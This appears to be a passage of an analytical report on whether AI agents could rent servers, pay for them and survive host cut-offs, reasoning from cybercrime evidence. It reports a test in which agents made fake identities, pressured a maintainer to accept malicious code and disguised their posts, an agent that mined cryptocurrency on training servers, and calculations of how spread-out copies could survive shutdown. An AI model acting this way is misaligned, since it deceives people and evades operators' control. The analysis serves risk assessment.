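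Florêncio and Herley conclude that nobody should put any faith in these surveys. That seems fair for national totals, where a single answer can add billions, but it doesn't apply to UK Finance's card figures, which come from the banks' own records.

The same concentration affects averages from court cases. Ho obtained an average of $1.8 million of service through each of his three known accounts under false names, but the median was $250,000, and the average without the largest account was $125,000. Florêncio and Herley recommend checking the median as well as the average, and distrusting any estimate that gives only the average.

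Even an accurate total of cybercrime losses would reveal little about how well hosts check their customers, because it wouldn't show how many accounts the losses came from or how many attempts failed.

### Estimating the successes that nobody noticed

Seized business records solve part of the problem because they list a company's customers and servers whether or not anyone complained about them. For that company, *d* is effectively 1. The records still don't include the applications hosts refused, and generalising from them means assuming the company was typical and kept honest records.

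When no such records exist, researchers can sometimes estimate a hidden total with capture-recapture, a method for counting animals. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and see how many are marked. Researchers can do the same with two lists of criminal servers by checking how many servers appear on both.

In an invented example, a host's abuse team finds 200 criminal accounts and an outside security company independently finds 150, of which 30 are on both lists. The security company therefore found 30 of the abuse team's 200, or 15 percent. If it also found 15 percent of all the criminal accounts, the total is 150 / 0.15 = 1,000. In general, with lists of *A* and *B* accounts and an overlap of *m*, the estimated total is

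*A* × *B* / *m*

The two lists together contain 320 different accounts, which leaves about 680 of the estimated 1,000 hidden. The lists share only 30 accounts, so even if chance is the only source of error, the true total could be anywhere from roughly 700 to 1,400.

The method assumes that appearing on one list doesn't affect an account's chance of appearing on the other. In practice it often does:

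- If the host and the security company exchange tips, the overlap grows and the estimate becomes too low. An overlap of 100 would give a total of only 300.
- If the host closes each account as soon as it finds it, the security company may never see those accounts. The overlap shrinks, and the estimate becomes too high.
- A server that changes its address between the two searches may look like two servers, which also makes the estimate too high.

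The most serious problem is accounts that neither list could ever include. If another 5,000 people use false names but pay on time and attract no complaints, the overlap is still 30 and the estimate is still 1,000. Capture-recapture can estimate how many detectable accounts both lists missed, but not how many accounts give nobody a reason to investigate. It also estimates only the number of successes, *n* × *p*, so calculating the pass rate, *p*, still requires the number of attempts, *n*.

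Audit studies provide that number and could also measure how often companies discover anonymous users. With a host's permission, researchers could open 100 accounts under invented names, use them in various ways and count how many the abuse team finds. The result would apply to criminals only if the researchers used the accounts as criminals do.

### 1.6 million blocked sign-ups an hour

The companies that run the checks see far more failed attempts than anyone else. In its 2025 report, Microsoft said that "bad bots" made more than 90 percent of the 15.9 billion requests to create a Microsoft account in the first half of that year. It also said it blocked about 1.6 million automated or fake sign-ups an hour over a whole year.

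It is tempting to combine the two. The bots' requests come to at least

0.9 × 15.9 billion / (181 × 24 hours) ≈ 3.3 million an hour

which is twice the number blocked, as if half of the bots got through. But the figures cover different periods. Microsoft had already published the 1.6 million figure in an earlier briefing, for April 2024 to April 2025. Suppose Microsoft blocked all 3.3 million attempts an hour from January to mid-April 2025. The average for the year would still be 1.6 million if bots had made about 0.9 million attempts an hour before that. The two figures are therefore compatible with a pass rate of zero as well as one of a half.

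Microsoft presumably used its own detection to decide which requests came from bots, so it would have counted any bots it missed as people. Suppose it blocked every request it attributed to bad bots, but a tenth of the remaining 1.6 billion also came from bots. Only about 1 percent of bot requests would have succeeded, but bots would still have opened almost 160 million accounts in six months. Microsoft evidently expects some fraudulent accounts to get through, since it advises other companies to deactivate any they identify later.

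Blocked attempts also can't be used as *n* because one bot may try many times. If a bot keeps trying until it gets an account, the average number of blocked attempts per success is

(1 − *p*) / *p*

which is 1 at a pass rate of 50 percent and 99 at a pass rate of 1 percent. A stricter check can therefore increase the number of blocked attempts without any more criminals trying, and without reducing the number of accounts they end up with.

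Most of these attempts may also have little to do with renting servers. Microsoft thinks some of the bots want free trial resources, but the count covers sign-ups across its services. Over the same year, it rejected 49,000 applications to its partner programmes from people posing as legitimate businesses, or fewer than six an hour. Those applications are probably closer to what someone would need to order a lot of computing power. Again, Microsoft didn't publish how many fraudulent applicants it accepted.

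A count of blocked attempts is good publicity, and Microsoft later repeated the 1.6 million figure in marketing material about its use of AI in security. The key figures Microsoft (2026) highlights from the following year's report don't include an updated count.

A provider could turn its counts into a pass rate by investigating a random sample of the accounts it accepted and of the attempts it blocked. Suppose it accepted 100,000 accounts and finds that 2 percent of the sample are fraudulent, which implies 2,000 in total. It also blocked 50,000 attempts and finds that 90 percent of those were fraudulent, or 45,000. The pass rate is

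2,000 / (2,000 + 45,000) ≈ 4.3%

This still counts repeated attempts separately, and the investigators would have to recognise a false name even when the customer pays and causes no trouble. But it would need only a few thousand careful reviews, and the provider could publish the result without revealing how its checks work.

### What each kind of evidence measures

In the table, "too high" and "too low" refer to the quantity in the middle column.

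| Evidence | What it measures | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Seized hosting records (MaxiDed) | Survival time, cost and scale | Survival time too low, because many leases expired before any cut-off |
| Outside searches for criminal hosting (Alrwais and colleagues) | Scale | Too low, because they miss servers rented by apparently ordinary customers |
| Takedowns and sanctions (booters, Stark) | Survival time and scale of whole businesses | Unclear, because police miss both short-lived businesses and those that are never caught |
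| Court cases (Ho, Parks) | Scale and survival time of single accounts | Scale too high, because large losses are more likely to reach court |
| Counts of botnet addresses (911 S5) | Scale of stolen access | Usually too high, because addresses accumulate over time |
| Payments to mining malware (Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil) | Scale of stolen computing, through its earnings | Too low, because some payments are not public |
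| Bank fraud statistics (UK Finance) | Pass rate of stolen cards | Unclear, because repeated attempts lower it and missing merchant data raises it |
| Monitoring of criminals' payment accounts (Karami and colleagues) | Survival time | Too high, because sellers who gave up at once are missing |
| Audit studies (Findley and colleagues) | Pass rate | Too high for completed purchases, because agents may ask for documents later |
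| Provider interviews (Stivala and colleagues) | None directly, but they help explain survival time | Monitoring may look better than it is, because careful hosts are more likely to take part |
| Prices of phone verification (Cambridge index) | Cost, and pass rate indirectly | Pass rate too low, because prices include profit |
| Controlled tests of bot detection (Venugopalan and colleagues) | Pass rate of one check | Too high for a whole sign-up, which has several checks |
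| Criminals' adverts (Ricaldi and colleagues) | Scale of supply, and cost where prices are given | Scale too high and cost too low, because many offers are unsold or fake |
| Loss surveys | None of the four | Losses too high, because exaggerated answers don't cancel out |
| Counts of blocked sign-ups (Microsoft) | Failed attempts only | Number of people trying too high, because bots retry |

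## What carries over from human criminals to AI agents

Even a complete record of criminals' attempts would only describe people. Applying it to AI agents takes an argument by analogy:

1. For about two decades, people who hid their names have rented servers and paid for them.
2. An agent can do the things that got those people past the checks.
3. Those people didn't need anything that an agent lacks.
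4. An agent with no accountable human could therefore rent servers and pay for them too.

MaxiDed's records and the court cases leave little doubt that criminals managed it. Researchers can test whether agents have the skills to do the same, though the answer changes with each generation of models. The claim that criminals needed nothing an agent lacks is the hardest to defend, because every criminal in the record had a body and a country to live in, and went on living after a host switched off a server.

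### A dispute among Segerie's readers

Segerie's post of 31 May 2024 led to a long exchange about whether anyone could stop agents from renting computers. The post's main critic thought it would be hard to prevent agents from earning money through crime, but that their payments for computing power would be "relatively easy to stop". The critic added that agents would become easier to find and shut down as they did more work.

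Another commenter doubted this, because it would mean controlling who buys or rents servers with eight H100 chips, a common unit for running large models. Someone else wrote that many sellers worldwide offered such chips with minimal identity checks, and one participant had rented three of these servers the week before without an identity check.

Three servers have 24 chips, almost as many as vDOS's income could have paid for. But the participant was presumably an ordinary customer with a working bank card, so the host had little reason to ask for more proof of identity. The anecdote is evidence that some hosts don't check identity documents, which is unsurprising when the law doesn't require them to. It is much weaker evidence that the same host would accept a buyer with no bank account.

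The two sides were partly answering different questions, so both could be right. The commenter who described the many sellers claimed only that agents of roughly human ability might be hard to eliminate completely, and explicitly did not claim that they could get 5 percent of the world's AI chips. The critic mainly argued that such agents would have too little computing power to keep up with AI companies.

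How much computing power an agent needs depends on its model. One participant made a rough estimate for a model with 10 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), split across 20 servers with eight chips each. At a dollar an hour per chip, the rent would be

20 × 8 × $1 × 24 = $3,840 a day

or about $115,000 a month, nearly six times what vDOS earned in its last months. The model would also need all 20 servers at once. If each were offline as often as a MaxiDed customer's spoofing server, about 14 days in 372, and the outages were independent, all 20 would be running only about 46 percent of the time. The agent would have to pay for spares. A model small enough for one server would cost $192 a day.

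Another objection in the same discussion was about income. Companies will run similar agents under human control, and competition between them will push the price of an agent's work down towards the cost of the computing power. An agent that hides its origins has higher costs. In the earlier invented example, a chip rents for $24 a day and failed attempts to open accounts add $6. If the price of the work falls to $24 a day, a company breaks even and the unidentified agent loses $6.

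This is a good argument about honest work, at least where many companies offer the same service. It doesn't apply to theft or extortion, where the agent would compete only with other criminals.

### What an agent lacks

An agent has no identity papers, but the criminals who obtained the most computing power didn't always use their own either. Ho sent documents in another man's name to AWS. Unlike an agent, though, a criminal can also use his real identity. Parks used his own businesses, and MaxiDed's merchants may have rented from hosts under their own names.

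Physical presence matters for checks that require a person, such as a video call, a visit to a phone shop or a parcel delivery. Renting a small server rarely involves such checks. For larger orders, an agent might need human accomplices, much as thieves need mules.

A crude market for such help already exists. The News' *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* described a website where agents post jobs and pay people in cryptocurrency. In February 2026 the site claimed more than 81,000 registered workers and about 80 active agents. The jobs were basic, such as collecting packages and holding signs. Few users had reportedly connected the wallet they needed to get paid, so it is unclear how many would have done any work.

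An accomplice who signs the contract or appears on the video call for an account also gives the police an identifiable person to question, even if that person knows nothing about the agent.

Safe jurisdictions help criminals keep their servers running despite complaints and stay out of foreign prisons. An AI agent could benefit from tolerant hosts as much as anyone, but it has no use for protection from extradition.

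In criminal markets, sellers judge buyers by their reputation, contacts and language. The seller who turned away Alrwais and colleagues for not speaking Russian would have had less reason to suspect a language model fluent in Russian. But reputation takes years of successful deals to build, and a newcomer is an obvious target for the many sellers who take payment and deliver nothing. MaxiDed, which sold openly to the public, would have been easier for an agent to deal with than a small host that took only trusted clients.

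Speed gives agents less of an advantage than it seems, because PurpleUrchin's ordinary software already opened several accounts a minute. Agents may have a greater advantage in persuading staff, which took Ho and Parks a lot of time, because an agent that can hold a convincing conversation could hold many at once. Past cases may therefore understate what agents could obtain, though hosts might respond by trusting written explanations less.

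Patience costs an agent money. Suppose a host raises a customer's quota after three months of paid bills. A person can wait for that at no cost, and sleep and eat whether or not the server is on. An agent that runs continuously on one chip at a dollar an hour spends

24 × 90 × $1 = $2,160

on rent in the meantime. It could save money by running only now and then, but something has to start it each time.

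### When the host switches off the agent itself

A criminal's server is a tool, so when a host cuts it off, the criminal is still there, usually with a copy of the files and some money, and can order another. The criminal therefore loses a few days of service per interruption, and MaxiDed's spoofing customers would still have had service for about 96 percent of the year.

An agent that runs on only one server can't order a replacement after a cut-off, because the cut-off stops the agent too. A stored copy elsewhere helps only if a person or another program rents a machine and starts it. In the same leases, the chance of getting through a year without a cut-off is 8 percent, so without that help the agent has a 92 percent chance of stopping for good. A criminal facing the same behaviour from hosts loses about 4 percent of the year.

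Running copies at several hosts reduces the risk. Suppose each server faces the constant daily risk implied by the spoofing leases, and any remaining copy can replace a lost server in two days, about as fast as MaxiDed promised delivery. With two servers, the agent would lose one or the other about five times a year. Each time, the chance that the second server also fails within two days is about 1.4 percent. The chance of losing both at some point in the year is therefore about

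5.1 × 0.014 ≈ 0.07

or 7 percent. The last column of the table adds an invented 20 percent chance that a single event closes every account in the same year.

| Servers at different hosts | Chance of losing all in a year, independent cut-offs | The same, with a 20% risk of a common cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 94% |
| 2 | 7% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 20% |

More copies hardly help when the main danger is something that could take them all down at once, such as a single wallet that paid for all the accounts or a detector update that identifies every copy. The calculation also assumes that the agent has enough money for each replacement and that a host accepts the order within two days. An agent whose first few applications fail is exposed for longer.

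Many agents depend on a model provider as well as a host. The developers of the strongest models generally keep them on their own servers and sell access, so an agent built on such a model stops if either company cuts it off. If each company independently has an 81 percent chance of leaving the agent alone for a month, the chance that both do is 0.81 × 0.81, or about 66 percent. An agent that runs its own copy of a freely downloadable model doesn't need a model provider, but it has to rent chips to run the model.

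### Nobody to arrest

Arrest ends criminal careers, whereas other measures, such as seizing the domain of a booter (a DDoS-for-hire service), only interrupt them. When one member of a gang is arrested, the others may also quit or give evidence.

A measure that removes the person behind a criminal business for years might remove an AI agent only until another copy starts. If police seize a server running an agent, they stop only that copy. Any copy running elsewhere has the same skills and may hold the same passwords, so it can continue the work. The threat of prison doesn't deter an agent either.

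Arrest matters less in the short run than it seems to, because Ho's and Parks's frauds had both ended long before police arrested them. The people in the record also were not deterred by the threat of arrest, so they resemble an agent in that respect. Their pass rates and survival times may carry over reasonably well, but the number of attempts may not, because fear of arrest presumably keeps many other people from trying.

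Authorities would also have some advantages against an agent that they lack against a human suspect. A host can delete a program within minutes under its terms of service, without the trial a suspect has a right to. A seized copy of the agent could help investigators recognise other copies, since they would all behave similarly. Police can still arrest any human who knowingly helps the agent.

### Test scores for obtaining computing power

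Tests of AI systems don't rely on an analogy to human criminals. RepliBench (2025), built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet. Its 20 evaluations include passing know-your-customer checks at financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

AISI tracked results on 11 of the 20 over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 percent. AISI still judged models "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions".

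The 60 percent figure combines different skills, tested in environments that AISI describes as controlled and simplified, so it is not the same kind of pass rate as the one used for hosts. A real company could still refuse an order from a model that completed every step correctly.

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* breaks down the results of the five best models in the third quarter of 2025. They did best at obtaining computing power and money, and had more trouble copying a model onto the new machine and keeping access to it. An agent would have to do all of these in a row. If it had a 60 percent chance at each of four stages and the results were independent, it would complete the whole sequence

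0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13

or 13 percent of the time. Retrying would raise that figure, and a stage that a model can never complete would reduce it to zero. The results are also more than a year old, and newer models would probably score higher.

### Fake identities in a British test

In July 2026, an AISI test unintentionally showed how newer models use false names. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated computer networks on which agents practise hacking. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

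Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21 percent, and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. But most of them were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often the behaviour would recur.

In that effort, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. The maintainer refused the change. Other agents working on the same task later found and reused accounts the first had left behind.

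The test conditions made this more likely. AISI gave the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking and did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. AISI's technical report, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's weblog, leaves open how far the model recognised that the people were real.

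The evidence on hosting is limited. The agent got past sign-up at a website that offers free accounts, as PurpleUrchin's much simpler software had done thousands of times. The known activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, too short to tell how long the accounts would have survived. All the agents ran on AISI's machines, so none had to pay for a server, and none tried to break out of those machines.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving the system and stopped every run within an hour. Few criminals have had a host that watched them so closely, and an agent on an ordinary rented server might have run for much longer before anyone stopped it.

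AISI is also the main source on its own incident. It declined interview requests from Scientific American but said it intended to have METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review.

### Mining on the developers' own servers

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by the developers of an Alibaba agent called ROME, describes how the agent took computing power nobody had assigned to it. ROME learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

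The developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals, so they compared the alert times with their training logs. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent ran code, and the logs showed it starting the relevant commands. It had diverted graphics chips to mining and, in one case, opened a connection that could give an outside computer access to the server. Neither action was requested or needed for any of its tasks.

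The matching times and logs are fairly strong evidence that the agent caused the traffic. But the developers' account doesn't give the number of episodes or the amount mined, or establish that the agent was trying to support itself. They describe the behaviour as a side effect of training.

The servers and the cloud account belonged to the developers, so ROME never had to pass a sign-up or payment check. The incident is instead evidence about monitoring. A cloud provider's firewall detected the agent's activity, and the alerts reached people who could act on them. But such monitoring is meant to detect mining and attempts to enter other systems. An agent that used the same chips to run its own model for paying customers might not have set off any alarm. The team also initially misunderstood the first alert, so the activity continued.

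### Agents with wallets of their own

Payment companies are making it easier for agents to spend money. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) describes x402, an open standard that lets websites charge agents in stablecoins, and a similar protocol from a consortium of payment companies. It also describes Terminal of Truths, an agent that received a wallet containing a joke cryptocurrency and promoted the coin until the holding was worth more than $1 million. That $1 million would pay for the 160 chips in the forum estimate for about 260 days, but selling so much of the coin would probably have lowered its price.

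Sellers may refuse an agent even if it has the money to pay. Daodu (2026) reports in *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* that Amazon and JPMorgan block agents that can pay in stablecoins. *The Agent Economy* (2026) treats centralised cloud companies as closed to agents because they require human payment methods, and proposes a market in which owners of chips sell directly to agents' wallets. Qu and colleagues are more optimistic about existing sellers, and name OpenRouter, which sells access to language models for cryptocurrency. Both views can be right if large cloud companies require ordinary payment methods and smaller sellers don't.

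*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) disputes that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. The wallet lets the agent pay without asking a person to approve each transaction, but whoever administers the server can still shut the agent down.

Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024, is probably the closest known case to an agent that pays for its own hosting. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), its agents hold their own wallets, issue cryptocurrency tokens to fund their running costs and create successor agents. Some survived and others died out. They run on sealed hardware, which can prevent even the person who deployed an agent from taking its keys.

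But people set up Spore.fun and chose a system suited to such agents, so it doesn't show what happens when an unidentified agent applies to a host that would prefer to identify its customers. There seems to be no published case of an agent that bought and kept its own servers without a human account holder. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because an agent that paid its bills and caused no trouble would be hard to find.

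Earning enough may still be the larger obstacle. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, a forum post, argues that agents can't yet survive on their own because they get stuck, spend money without making progress and need people to get them working again. That judgement could soon be out of date, since it depends on the current models rather than on checks by hosting companies.

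### A foothold, a lasting operation and growth

People who say an agent could or couldn't get past the checks may mean different things. One claim is that an agent could rent some computing power for a while. A stronger claim is that it could keep running for months or years, and an even stronger one is that it could grow to a large scale.

Evidence from cybercrime gives good support to the claim that an AI agent could gain a small foothold by renting a server. The agent needs only one successful application and can easily submit many. Small servers are cheap, hosts often don't ask for identity documents, and the criminals who rented them usually didn't need a long relationship with staff or a trusted name. The main doubt is whether the agent has money in a form the host accepts. The server may also be too small to run a capable model, in which case the agent would still depend on a company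 that sells access to one.

Cybercrime only partly supports the idea that an AI agent could sustain a lasting operation. First VPN, 911 S5 and MaxiDed each ran for at least seven years, so hosting checks don't prevent long-lived businesses. But those businesses were run by people, who could rebuild after every loss because they didn't themselves run on the machines. An agent could do the same only by keeping several copies of itself at separate hosts and earning enough to pay for them all. AISI's 2025 results suggest that keeping access was among the things models did worst.

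Past cybercrime offers little evidence that AI agents could grow to a large scale. At his peak, Ho used about $119,000 of service a day, enough to rent almost 5,000 chips at a dollar an hour each. But he did this for less than a month, on unpaid bills, through one account that the provider could close. Criminals who paid for their servers had far less to spend. Botnets grew to millions of devices, but most of them were useless for running large models.

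The critic's point about detection also becomes more important with size. If each copy has a chance *q* per month of exposing the whole group, *N* copies all escape notice for a month with probability

(1 − *q*)^*N*

If *q* is 1 percent, that is 90 percent for ten copies and 13 percent for 200. One commenter replied that agents could work in separate groups, so that discovering one group wouldn't expose the rest. Criminal networks have survived this way, but their members differ from each other more than copies of one model do.

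The same exchange raised the possibility that an AI agent with enough computing power could add skilled workers by copying itself. Evidence from cybercrime can't settle this, because no criminal has ever been able to do it. A criminal business that wants to expand has to find, pay and trust more people, which limits its size even when servers are easy to get.
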